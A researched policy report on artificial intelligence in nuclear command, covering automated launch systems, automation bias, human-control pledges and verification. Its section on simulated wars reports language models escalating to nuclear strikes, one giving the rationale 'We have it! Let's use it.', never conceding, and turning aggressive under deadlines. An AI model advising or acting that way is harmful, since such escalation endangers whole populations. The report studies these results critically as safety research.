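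A computer could remove that choice. Unless someone programs it to, it will not hold back from a suicidal launch, so Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) argue in *Delegating Destruction* that an automated threat should be easier to believe. They compare it to the game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who throws his steering wheel out of the window can no longer swerve, so the other driver, if she sees this, must swerve to avoid a crash.

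An automated launch threat can be dangerous because the system works as intended. If Russia had a machine that would launch nuclear weapons only if NATO forces crossed a line it had announced, invading Estonia would be less risky for Russia, because NATO would be more likely to stay away. But the machine would start a nuclear war if a NATO government thought the threat was a bluff and sent forces across the line, or if a pilot crossed it by mistake, even if Russia's leader had changed his mind by then. If both sides built such machines to enforce incompatible demands, neither could back down.

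A real machine would also make errors. If it had a one in 1,000 chance of firing by mistake each day, leaving it on for a 30-day crisis would carry a 3% risk of nuclear war even if NATO obeyed. Schwartz and Horowitz accept that leaders may be reluctant to take such risks or give up personal control. A leader could keep a secret override, but the other side would have less reason to believe the threat if it suspected one.

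### Perimeter and the proposal for an American version

The Soviet Union built a partly automated system called Perimeter, also known as Dead Hand, during the Cold War. Once someone had switched it on, it worked in three steps:

- It used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to look for a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory.
- If it detected one, it checked whether it still had a communications link to the Soviet leadership.
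- If the link was dead, it treated the leaders as dead and passed the authority to launch to a lower-ranking officer in a protected bunker.

Perimeter therefore automated the judgement that an attack had happened and the transfer of authority, but left the launch to the officer. He could still refuse if the sensors were wrong and communications had only broken down. Perimeter followed fixed rules and did not use machine learning. According to Schwartz and Horowitz, it may still be active in some form.

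*Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) describes Perimeter as fundamentally defensive because it was meant to guarantee retaliation after an American first strike. A threat to retaliate is easier to believe than a threat to start a war, since a country that has already suffered a nuclear attack has less to lose. Perimeter mainly addressed doubts about whether anyone would be alive and able to order retaliation, rather than whether they would be willing to.

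In 2019 Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued that the United States might need its own "automated strategic response system based on artificial intelligence". They feared that hypersonic weapons, stealthy cruise missiles and underwater drones would leave American leaders too little time to respond. Their concern about time is reasonable, but an automated system is hard to justify for a country whose submarines can survive a first strike and fire later. Better-protected communications and a clear line of succession would meet much of the need without the risk of an automatic launch. Participants in a discussion on ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* also concluded that the United States doesn't need an automated nuclear chain of command, though they thought Russia did.

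The Pentagon does not seem to be rushing to use AI in nuclear operations. Paul Scharre and Michael Depp, who study military AI, told War on the Rocks (2026) that this use was "taking a back seat" to planning, intelligence analysis and office work.

### What British MPs and voters said they would do

No government has openly used an automated launch system to coerce another, so Schwartz and Horowitz tested their argument with a survey experiment. In their scenario, set in 2030, Russia is still led by Vladimir Putin and has invaded Estonia. It threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces in Estonia. Putin would decide whether to fire in one version, while in the other an AI system would fire automatically if Russia's early-warning sensors detected NATO's missiles or aircraft.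 In both versions, British and American intelligence has confirmed the order.

The researchers surveyed two samples of the British public and then a sample of members of parliament (MPs). Each member of the public saw only one of these versions, while the MPs saw both in random order. In the first survey, the researchers said outright that a computer would make the final decision instead of Putin. They left this out of the later surveys because a real system might have an override.

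| | Public, September 2023 | Public, February 2024 | MPs, October 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People surveyed | 800 | about 1,060 | 117 |
| Did automation make an attack seem more likely if NATO crossed the line? | Yes, by 12.3 percentage points | Yes | No clear difference (about 39% for both) |
| Did it reduce support for crossing the line? | Yes | No clear difference | Yes, by about 9 points |
| Did it make an accidental attack seem more likely? | Yes, by over 13 points | Yes | No clear difference |

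In the first survey, 20% of people strongly opposed crossing Russia's line when a machine would decide, compared with 10.9% when Putin would. Between 42% and 47% still supported crossing it. Automation did not make respondents see Russia as significantly more threatening or want more military spending, which suggests that it might do an aggressor less political harm than Schwartz and Horowitz had expected.

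The MPs' answers are harder to explain. According to the theory, automation persuades people to back down by making an attack seem more likely. The MPs became more willing to back down, but did not think an attack was significantly more likely. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have been less sure of their estimates when a machine was involved, or may have thought backing down would be easier to justify to voters. The survey did not test either explanation. The result is also fairly fragile, since nine percentage points of 117 MPs is about ten people.

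A survey can show how a detail changes people's first reaction to a story. In a real crisis, MPs would have more time, party leaders would press them, and allies would want to know what Britain would do. The prime minister would hear from intelligence officers and military commanders. The government might respond in ways the survey didn't offer, such as threatening retaliation or sending help that stayed just within Russia's limits.

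The scenario also said that intelligence had confirmed the system was on, which spared the aggressor one of its main difficulties, proving this to the other side. Schwartz and Horowitz recognise that this could matter, and suggest that a government might try to prove its claim with a demonstration or a public statement. But a demonstration would show only that the machine could fire, not that it was connected to real missiles or had no override. If certainty that the machine is on raises the perceived chance of attack by 12 points, the increase might be about 6 points among people who think there is only an even chance that it is on.

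The experiment therefore gives modest evidence that automation could make a nuclear threat more effective. It gives very little evidence that a leader would risk switching the machine on, because it did not include the people who would make that decision.

### The 1983 false alarm and automation bias

AI is more likely to enter *nuclear command, control and communications* (NC3), the people and systems that warn of an attack, inform leaders' decisions and transmit launch orders. In the half-hour or less before a missile arrives, officers must check the warning, reach the leaders and explain the options. The leaders must then decide while they can still send an order.

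On 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, knew that the system was new and relatively untested. He judged the alarm was probably false and did not report an attack to his superiors. The system had mistaken unusual sunlight on clouds for missiles. According to Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025), the authorities reprimanded Petrov for failing to follow protocol. Nobody knows what the Soviet leaders would have done if he had reported an attack, but they would have had little time to find the mistake.

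An officer with a more reliable system might be less sceptical because of *automation bias*, the tendency to trust a computer's output too much and stop checking it. Suppose a warning system raises a false alarm once every ten years and the officers on duty catch nine out of ten, so one a century reaches the country's leaders. A new system raises a false alarm only once a century, but the officers trust it so completely that they pass on every alarm. The leaders still get one false alarm a century, and they have more reason to believe it because the new system is more reliable.

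The example assumes an extreme loss of vigilance, but it shows why testing the machine alone isn't enough. Chatham House points out that the American Patriot missile-defence system shot down several friendly aircraft in 2003, even though human operators were involved. A modern neural network's reasoning can also be hard to explain, so an officer with only a few minutes may have no practical way to check it.

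A computer can also reinforce what its users already believe. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025), an earlier version of their study, describes a Soviet program called VRYAN that assessed the risk of an American first strike. Soviet officials fed it mostly information that supported their fears, and its biased assessments contributed to another nuclear scare in 1983, when the Soviet Union raised the readiness of its nuclear forces in response to a NATO exercise called Able Archer. Better software would not necessarily have corrected this bias because, unlike the error in Petrov's system, it came from the information users chose to enter.

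### Language models in simulated wars

A language model could advise leaders more flexibly, by summarising intelligence, predicting an opponent's response or comparing options. Researchers have tested how such models behave in a crisis by having them play war games, usually as leaders rather than advisers.

The best-known early study, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), used five models that AI companies have since replaced. In each game, eight copies of one model led eight fictional countries for 14 simulated days, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from peace talks to nuclear attack. Each model played ten games that began peacefully, ten that began with an invasion and ten that began with a cyberattack, for a total of 150 games.

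All five models escalated at the start, and none showed a statistically significant move towards peace over a whole game. GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never used nuclear weapons, while GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat used them in 0.1% to 0.2% of their actions. Because each game contained hundreds of actions, GPT-3.5 averaged 1.2 nuclear attacks per game even when the game began peacefully.

The fifth model, GPT-4-Base, chose nuclear attack for about 7% of its actions, or roughly 20 times a game. One explanation it generated was "We have it! Let's use it." But it had not been trained to follow instructions and avoid harmful answers, and Rivera and colleagues warn that it does not represent the models companies sell. Its results are better evidence of the value of that training than of what an AI military adviser would recommend.

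In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) used newer models and gave them more chance to build a reputation. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games totalling 329 turns. Each pair of models met six times, and each model also played once against itself. In every turn, each player predicted the other's move, announced an intended action and then chose an action, which could be different. Occasionally the program replaced the chosen action with a more aggressive one to imitate an accident, and only the player whose action was replaced was told.

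In 95% of the games, at least one side used *tactical* nuclear weapons, which are less powerful and meant for the battlefield. The exception was a game that GPT-5.2 played against itself. In 76% of games, at least one side threatened a *strategic* nuclear attack, which could destroy the other country. The table shows how often each model reached each level, counting both sides when it played itself.

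| Model | Tactical nuclear use | Threat of strategic attack | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

In the last column, 14% means two cases and 7% means one, because each model appeared 14 times. In both of GPT-5.2's cases, the model chose a lower level of nuclear escalation and the accident rule raised it to the maximum. Gemini was the only model that chose all-out war deliberately.

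The models also never chose an option that involved a concession. When one side raised its nuclear alert level or took a more serious nuclear step, the other de-escalated only 25% of the time. This counts against the idea that a nuclear threat will calm a crisis, although the result comes from models playing other models.

GPT-5.2's behavior changed the most between scenarios. In games without a deadline, it used tactical nuclear weapons in only one of its six appearances and lost every game it played against another model. With a deadline, it used them in all eight appearances and won six. Payne concludes that a model that seems restrained in one test may become aggressive when it faces defeat by a fixed time. A crisis may well impose such a deadline, so safety tests without one could be misleading. But no scenario was played both with and without a deadline, and Payne acknowledges that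 other features of the scenarios could explain part of the change.

### How much the games can show

The strongest reason for doubt is that the games encouraged some of the behaviour they measured. Payne calls his scenarios deliberately artificial, with fictional states and conditions for victory. The instructions described one leader as unpredictable, and in some scenarios a player was told that its opportunity might not come again. A model that escalates after reading this may be performing its assigned role well. The same model might give a very different answer to someone who asked for advice on avoiding war.

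Rivera and colleagues also call their study a proof of concept rather than a full assessment of the risk. They point out that small changes in instructions can alter a model's answers, that a test may not measure what it is meant to measure, and that a model's training data may have included similar material. They suspect that the models learned to escalate from scholarly writing, which covers how crises get worse more than how they end, but they did not test this.

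Payne criticises earlier studies for typically relying on single decisions or very simple payoffs. This criticism is fair for many experiments but less so for Rivera's games, which lasted 14 turns and gave most of the models a record of earlier events. Payne's games have a larger range of actions and better records of the models' reasoning, but there are only 21 of them.

Comparing the models with people would help separate the models' behaviour from the effects of the game. Payne cites research by Lamparth and colleagues, who found that language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. However, Rivera and colleagues cite a study of older war games in which heavy use of computers also made nuclear use more likely. Abstract games may weaken everyone's sense of what a nuclear attack would mean. Researchers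 can't settle the question from real crises either, because no country has used nuclear weapons in war since 1945 and there have been few close calls.

These experiments are therefore weak evidence about how often an AI adviser would recommend nuclear war, but better evidence that its advice could depend on wording, deadlines and the choice of model. That is a serious weakness in a system officials would consult under pressure. Payne says that no one proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions. But Rivera and colleagues worry that people who rely heavily on a model's advice may follow it with little thought, so that the advice in practice determines the decision.

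### The pressure that good advice creates

A better model might fix bad recommendations, but accurate advice can also speed up a crisis. If both rivals had accurate AI advisers, they could enter the same cycle of fear that better missile tracking can feed. Each adviser would correctly report the other side's preparations, but so quickly that leaders would have little time to find out what those preparations meant.

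Suppose that during a three-day crisis one government or the other makes a move every 12 hours, and that each move has a 1% chance of starting a nuclear war. They make six moves, and the total risk is about 6%. If AI lets them respond every half hour, they could make 144 moves in the same time. With the same risk per move, the chance of war would rise to 76%. To keep it at 6%, the risk per move would have to be about 24 times lower.

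A real crisis wouldn't follow this formula. Faster communication might end it sooner, and a government with better information might see that it had no need to act. But the example shows that greater speed can cancel out the benefit of greater accuracy, because a modest reduction in the error rate would not make up for a much larger number of chances to make mistakes.

Neither government can easily solve this by slowing down alone. If one side takes an hour to study each warning and the other can act in five minutes, the slower side may fear losing its missiles before it decides. That gives it a reason to adopt the faster system, even if both sides would prefer to take an hour. In 2010 automated trading systems drove the stock market down by about a trillion dollars in minutes. The market recovered, but a government could not reverse a nuclear launch after finding that both sides had reacted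 too quickly.

### How AI could lower the risk

AI can also give leaders more time to decide by speeding up the confirmation of a warning. Suppose a missile will arrive in 30 minutes, officials need ten minutes to confirm the warning, and the military needs five to send an order. The leaders have 15 minutes to decide. If AI cuts the confirmation to two minutes, they have 23. This helps only if they can use the extra eight minutes to ask questions or contact the rival, rather than being expected to decide eight minutes sooner.

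More reliable sensors would make false alarms and surprise attacks less likely. They could also give leaders less reason to act on a doubtful signal, because leaders would trust the system to detect a real attack. The main reason to expect an improvement is that AI can combine large amounts of data quickly. Schwartz and Horowitz note that this ability matters less when the opponent has a small arsenal, because there is less data to process.

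The main obstacle is that developers have no examples of a nuclear war to train a model on. They can use missile tests and simulations, but these may not include the unusual cloud or sensor fault that causes the next false alarm. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* adds that an opponent could try to fool the system by manipulating its input. A warning system should therefore show which sensors support an alarm and which do not, so that an officer can question it. A single confidence score would be quicker to read but would give the officer less evidence to examine.

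Some uses of AI carry less risk because they don't require a decision within minutes. AI could help inspectors find nuclear facilities in satellite images, which might make arms control agreements easier to verify. It could also search a country's own nuclear command system for weaknesses before an enemy finds them. In war games that Schwartz and Horowitz describe, many human players who learned of a flaw in a rival's system chose to exploit it. In one scenario, between 11% and 21% of the groups with such an advantage launched a nuclear attack. Repairing such flaws would therefore be worthwhile, although a rival could use similar software to look for them.

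A speaker in Texas National Security Review's *Challenges and Opportunities for AI in Military Systems* (2026) suggested that AI in nuclear command could be destabilising at first and become less so as people learned to use it. That is plausible for everyday military work, where users see their mistakes and correct them. It is less reassuring for nuclear warning. Officers can practise with simulated alarms but will rarely, if ever, face a real attack, so they could go decades without learning whether they trust the machine too much.

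## The pledge to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons

The simplest response to automated launches and overtrusted machine advice is to require a person to make or approve the decision before the system acts. Diplomats call this keeping a *human in the loop*. At least five of the nine nuclear-armed states have accepted some version of this rule, but none of the nine voted for the United Nations resolution that demands it.

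### Three versions of the promise

The United States, Britain and France made their version of the pledge in 2022, in a joint paper for that year's conference on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). Under this treaty, five recognised nuclear powers promise to pursue disarmament and all other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons. The three governments said they would keep human control and involvement in "all actions critical to informing and executing" a decision to use nuclear weapons. In its review of nuclear policy that October, the United States promised to keep a human "in the loop" for the same kinds of action. All three countries repeated the commitment in France's *Explanation of vote* (2025), so the American promise has continued under a new president.

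On 16 November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed on the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". On 1 December 2025, the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), which demands human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), including any parts that use AI.

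| Text | What people must control | Who accepted it |
|---|---|---|
| Western statements, 2022 | Every action "critical to informing and executing" a decision to use nuclear weapons | United States, Britain, France |
| Biden and Xi, 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | United States, China |
| Resolution 80/23, 2025 | The whole of NC3 | 118 states, none of them nuclear-armed |

The differences matter for a system like Perimeter, in which sensors determine whether an attack has happened and an officer then decides whether to launch. Perimeter would satisfy the sentence that Biden and Xi agreed on, because a person makes the final decision. But it would probably break the Western promise, because a machine's finding that the country is under attack and its leaders are dead is surely critical to informing that decision. Russia was not a party to either statement.

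None of the three texts is legally binding. In the resolution, the Assembly also urged nuclear-armed states to publish policies confirming that their systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions" to use nuclear weapons, and to explain voluntarily how they put this into practice. According to an automatic transcript of the United Nations' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025), Mexico, which proposed the resolution, assured other delegations that the text created no new process or mechanism. Egypt voted for it but regretted that Mexico had given up much of its original ambition in trying to win over nuclear powers, who still "elected to turn their back".

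### Why no nuclear-armed state voted for the resolution

The Assembly adopted the resolution by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. According to RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, six of the nine votes against came from countries with nuclear weapons (France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, Britain and the United States), while China, India and Pakistan abstained. An earlier vote in the First Committee, which handles disarmament for the Assembly, was 115 to 8, also with 44 abstentions. Argentina and Burundi were among the eight opposed, Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6* reported.

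France, speaking also for Britain and the United States, said that the text did not sufficiently reflect the potential benefits of AI. This is fair, since the text mentions only benefits for disarmament, such as better verification, and leaves out the possibility that AI could make warnings more reliable. But the omission seems a weak reason for the three countries to vote against a policy they already have, especially since the resolution doesn't prohibit AI in nuclear command and takes note of the French and British promise in their own words.

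A more likely reason is that the three did not want the Assembly to supervise that policy. The American delegation was open about this when it opposed a broader resolution on military AI the same autumn, warning of "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control" (Klare, 2025, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*). RSIS likewise suspects that the nuclear powers wanted to prevent even a non-binding text from creating expectations about their conduct. The demand for control over whole systems also goes further than the Western promise, which covers only actions that each government considers critical.

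The other nuclear-armed states had different reasons:

- Russia thought it premature for the Assembly to discuss the subject before the nuclear powers had discussed it among themselves, RSIS reports.
- China's reasoning was similar to that of the other nuclear powers, according to RSIS, though it abstained.
- Pakistan said the text left out risks beyond NC3 and overlooked differences in how states run these systems and what they disclose.
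- India said that people would take any decision to use its nuclear weapons, but that states had no common understanding of some concepts in the text. It also thought AI might improve NC3 and did not want to stigmatise a whole technology, according to the United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025).

Israel and North Korea explained their positions on other nuclear texts in those two meetings but did not mention this one in their speeches.

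India's complaint about unclear concepts is the hardest to dismiss, because some supporters shared it. Switzerland voted in favour but said the text did not address what is specific about ensuring human control of nuclear weapons. It also thought the preamble mixed up ordinary computer faults with dangers particular to AI. Japan, which relies on American nuclear protection, abstained because it wanted a better balance between risks and opportunities. These are good reasons to improve the wording, but they don't explain why a government could not say publicly how its own rule works.

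### The wording that disappeared from the 2026 treaty conference

Supporters had another chance at the eleventh NPT review conference, held in New York from 27 April to 22 May 2026. The first draft of the final document referred to keeping human control over nuclear weapons. It also covered the mixing of conventional and nuclear forces and "interference in communications and command and control". The last draft had none of this, only a milder reference to discussing the risks and benefits of new technologies, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026).

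Tariq Rauf, a former official of the International Atomic Energy Agency, writes in *The Bomb Wins Again* (2026) that only Russia had opposed the language on AI in earlier drafts, and that it insisted on hedging that would have made the language meaningless. Sethi and Samudra (2026), in *The NPT's Ownership Crisis*, agree that Russia objected, calling the reference unnecessary. But they do not say that Russia was alone, and they treat the deletion as a refusal by nuclear-armed states in general. They list Indonesia, Mexico, Switzerland, South Korea and the Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries, among those who had endorsed some version of the reference.

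Together, the two accounts are strong evidence that Russia objected. The claim that nobody else did rests on Rauf, and even if it is true, silence is weak evidence of support. The conference works by consensus, so one objection can be enough to remove a sentence, and any other government that disliked this one had no need to speak. Three others had voted against a similar demand six months earlier. Flatoff and Kimball (2026), in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, also report that the five recognised nuclear powers worked together to remove more specific disarmament commitments from the draft, though they do not mention AI among these. It is safest to say that Russia is the only country a published account names as objecting to the AI wording.

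The conference failed because of a dispute over Iran, not the one over AI. The United States insisted on a paragraph saying that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons, and Iran refused to accept it. The conference's president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, then decided not to put the final document forward. If the members had settled the dispute over Iran, they might have adopted a final document that no longer mentioned human control.

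### Appeals from people without nuclear weapons

In July 2026, a group of Nobel laureates, technologists and nuclear experts issued a declaration from Rome urging governments, with help from AI developers, to prevent the reckless integration of AI into nuclear operations, according to the Arms Control Today editorial *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026). Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association, who wrote the editorial, considers human control necessary but insufficient, because states have no agreed definitions or means of holding each other to account.

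India's delegate, Manish Tewari, repeated in the First Committee on 19 October 2026 that humans should make the decision to use nuclear weapons, according to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026). Later that month, the committee voted 150 to 7, with 25 abstentions, for a general text from Japan about abolishing nuclear weapons, not on AI in nuclear command (Jiji Press' *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution* (2026)). In early December, the 75 countries that have committed to abolition called on every nuclear-armed state to keep its weapons under human control, WGAU's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026) reported. The appeal shows that many governments support the rule, but none of the 75 has nuclear weapons, so none is in a position to break it.

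The United States and China also announced a dialogue on AI in September 2026. The dialogue could be more useful than another declaration if officials used it to work out what the 2024 pledge requires, since both governments have already accepted the pledge and both have nuclear weapons.

### What a person in the loop would still not control

Suppose a warning system reports to a president that missiles are on their way. The software recommends three responses, all of them nuclear, and she has six minutes to decide. She chooses one. A human has controlled the decision, as Biden and Xi said a human should, but software supplied the evidence and the options, and the need to fire before the missiles land set the deadline. The pledge guarantees that she can refuse, but it doesn't make her more likely to do so.

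The Western version offers more protection because it also covers the actions that inform her. How much protection it offers depends largely on what "involvement" means. An analyst who compares the raw sensor data with a separate source before the warning goes further can catch an error. An officer who watches the same screen and presses "confirm" is also involved, but may catch very little if automation bias leads him to trust the machine. A useful definition would have to specify what information and how much time the person needs, and whether they have a source independent of the software they are checking.

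No version of the pledge covers conventional forces. Even with humans in complete control of every nuclear weapon, a navy could use AI to track a rival's missile submarines. If the rival responded by adopting launch on warning, its leaders would have less time for the human judgement the pledge is meant to protect.

The pledge is most useful against the automated threats described by Schwartz and Horowitz. An automated threat deters nobody unless the state that built it announces it. A state that had pledged to keep humans in control would then be admitting that it broke its word, and might lose support from countries that cared little about the original dispute. The risk of losing support may not stop a desperate leader, but it gives the pledge some value even without inspectors. The pledge is less useful against a state that secretly relies too much on a warning system, because that state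 has no such reason to reveal what it is doing.

### Checking a promise about software

Under New START, a treaty between the United States and Russia, inspectors could verify compliance by visiting missile bases and counting warheads. The treaty expired in February 2026, leaving the two largest nuclear arsenals without agreed limits or inspections. Even if a new treaty restored the visits, counting warheads would reveal nothing about the software that advises people when to fire them.

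A program takes up no visible space, and engineers can replace it after the inspectors leave. It might also have one setting that recommends a launch and another that orders one. A country could demonstrate the first setting honestly and switch to the second in a crisis. An honest government would have as much trouble proving that its automatic launch system is off as the aggressor in the Estonia scenario has proving that its system is on.

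One partial solution is a digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from a program. If anyone alters the program, the code changes. Inspectors could record the fingerprint on one visit and compare it on the next. A match would show that the program had not changed, but not what it would do in an unfamiliar crisis, or whether another computer could also send a launch order. To check for other such computers, inspectors would have to examine the whole network. No nuclear power is likely to allow this, because the inspectors might discover how to disable the network. RSIS points out that states design NC3 to be isolated and opaque, and are reluctant to disclose any details.

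Physical safeguards are easier to demonstrate. If a missile can launch only after two officers turn keys by hand, a government could show visitors the mechanism without showing them its code. It could also let foreign officers watch an exercise in which people reject a false warning. Visitors would still have to trust that the other launch sites worked the same way, and nobody can inspect how carefully an officer will think during a real attack.

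Verification may matter least for the narrowest promise, which is not to let a machine decide whether a country goes to nuclear war. Most leaders don't want that anyway, so rivals can reasonably believe them. A promise to keep people closely involved in warning and planning is harder to believe, because careful human review sacrifices some of the speed that militaries want from AI. According to Kimball, the American, Chinese and Russian militaries are all racing to add AI to command systems to process more information faster.

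### Breaks in the chain and more time to decide

Kimball suggests technical talks on automated *firebreaks*, which are limits inside command systems that block AI from taking actions that could lead to nuclear escalation. Stock exchanges similarly suspend trading after a sudden fall in prices. A firebreak might stop software from assigning a drone to a target near a nuclear base until a senior officer had approved it. This would slow a crisis in which two automated systems were reacting to each other.

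A firebreak has to detect the dangerous action, which is difficult when the same radar or satellite serves both conventional and nuclear forces. Commanders may also fear that an enemy who knew about the pause would attack during it. But a government that installs a firebreak gains some protection from its own mistakes even if its rival does nothing, which makes firebreaks a better starting point than measures that depend on trust.

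Ending launch on warning would deal with the shortage of time more directly. Suppose a warning system never misses a real attack but sends the country's leaders one false alarm every hundred years. In an ordinary year, with a 1 in 10,000 chance of attack, an alarm has about a 1% chance of being real:

0.0001 / (0.0001 + 0.01) ≈ 1%.

In a month-long crisis with a 1 in 100 chance of attack, the chance that an alarm is real rises to about 92%, because the chance of a false alarm in that month is only 1 in 1,200. A leader would then have good reason to believe the alarm, but launching in response would still carry an 8% chance of starting a nuclear war by mistake. Better software could lower that risk, but waiting for confirmed explosions would reduce it almost to zero.

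Governments resist waiting to retaliate because they might lose their silo-based missiles. This objection is serious for a state that depends on silos and doubts that its submarines or mobile launchers would survive. It is weaker for the United States, whose submarines could retaliate later, though American planners value being able to use every part of their arsenal. A promise to wait is also easy to break. Storing warheads away from missiles would make the promise more convincing, but in a crisis each side might rush to reattach them for fear that the other would finish first. Since 1998, India has sponsored a resolution calling for lower alert levels, but the largest nuclear powers have not adopted them.

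### Limiting what nuclear weapons are for

Under a *sole-purpose* doctrine, a country would declare that it has nuclear weapons only to deter a nuclear attack. This is close to a promise of *no first use*, which China and India have both made. If rivals believed either pledge, they would be less afraid of a first strike and so less tempted to strike first themselves. India told the First Committee in October that it was ready to turn its policy into a multilateral legal arrangement.

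The United States has promised to protect its allies with nuclear weapons if necessary, and some of those allies want the threat to cover a conventional invasion. Russia has a different reason to resist a no-first-use pledge: NATO's conventional forces are stronger than its own, and it uses nuclear threats to deter them. At the 2026 treaty conference, a reference to no first use was removed from the draft along with the wording on human control.

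If AI makes a rival's nuclear launchers easier to find, a country could keep its promise and still destroy them with conventional missiles. The rival would care more about losing its deterrent than about which kind of weapon destroyed it. A sole-purpose doctrine would therefore do more for stability if both sides also limited conventional threats to each other's nuclear forces.

### Limits on tracking submarines and attacking command systems

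States could agree to keep submarine-hunting ships and drones out of certain waters so that missile submarines could hide there. This would directly protect a country's ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack, and ships near the boundary would be fairly easy to spot. But navies also hunt submarines for ordinary reasons, such as protecting merchant shipping, and would not want to give up the sensors or the practice. A navy that tracks submarines better than its rival would also lose more from the agreement. If the agreement broke down, an enemy would know roughly where to look, which is a particular problem for a country with only one or two submarines at sea.

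An agreement not to attack NC3 would protect communications that both sides need. A president who has lost contact with her forces can't order retaliation or a ceasefire. The first draft at the 2026 conference came close to this idea when it mentioned interference in command and control. Armed forces resist such an agreement because the same satellites and cables often carry conventional orders, which makes them attractive targets in a conventional war. Intelligence agencies also want access to a rival's networks, and seeking that access can look like preparing for an attack.

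Kimball writes that India attacked infrastructure related to nuclear weapons during its 2025 war with Pakistan, but Indian officers have denied hitting a suspected nuclear storage site. This disagreement shows why a rule would need an agreed list of protected places, and why governments that keep those places secret would hesitate to write one.

### Keeping a line open

A reliable communication link between leaders would address a different danger, that one side misreads what the other is doing. If an AI system reported that a rival was preparing to launch, a president could ask the rival's leader about it before acting. The rival leader might lie, but a leader whose missile had gone off course would want a way to say so, and could point to evidence the other side could check.

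Crisis communication is the measure that governments resist least. At the 2026 conference, 50 countries supported a Swiss statement that credited it, among other measures, with helping to prevent nuclear war. The United States and Britain belonged to a group that called for "crisis-proof communication lines", according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *RevCon Ended Without Consensus. Risk Reduction Did Not* (2026). The last draft of the failed document still mentioned crisis communication. The institute has an interest in describing the support as strong, because it promotes its own design, CATALINK, which would connect the leaders of several nuclear-armed states through technology that all of them could inspect.

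Building CATALINK is easier than getting leaders to use it. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. A government may refuse a call to show anger, or because it thinks a dependable hotline would encourage its rival to take more risks. CATALINK could keep a connection working when other networks fail, but governments would have to agree beforehand who answers calls and how quickly. They could practise this every month without revealing any code.
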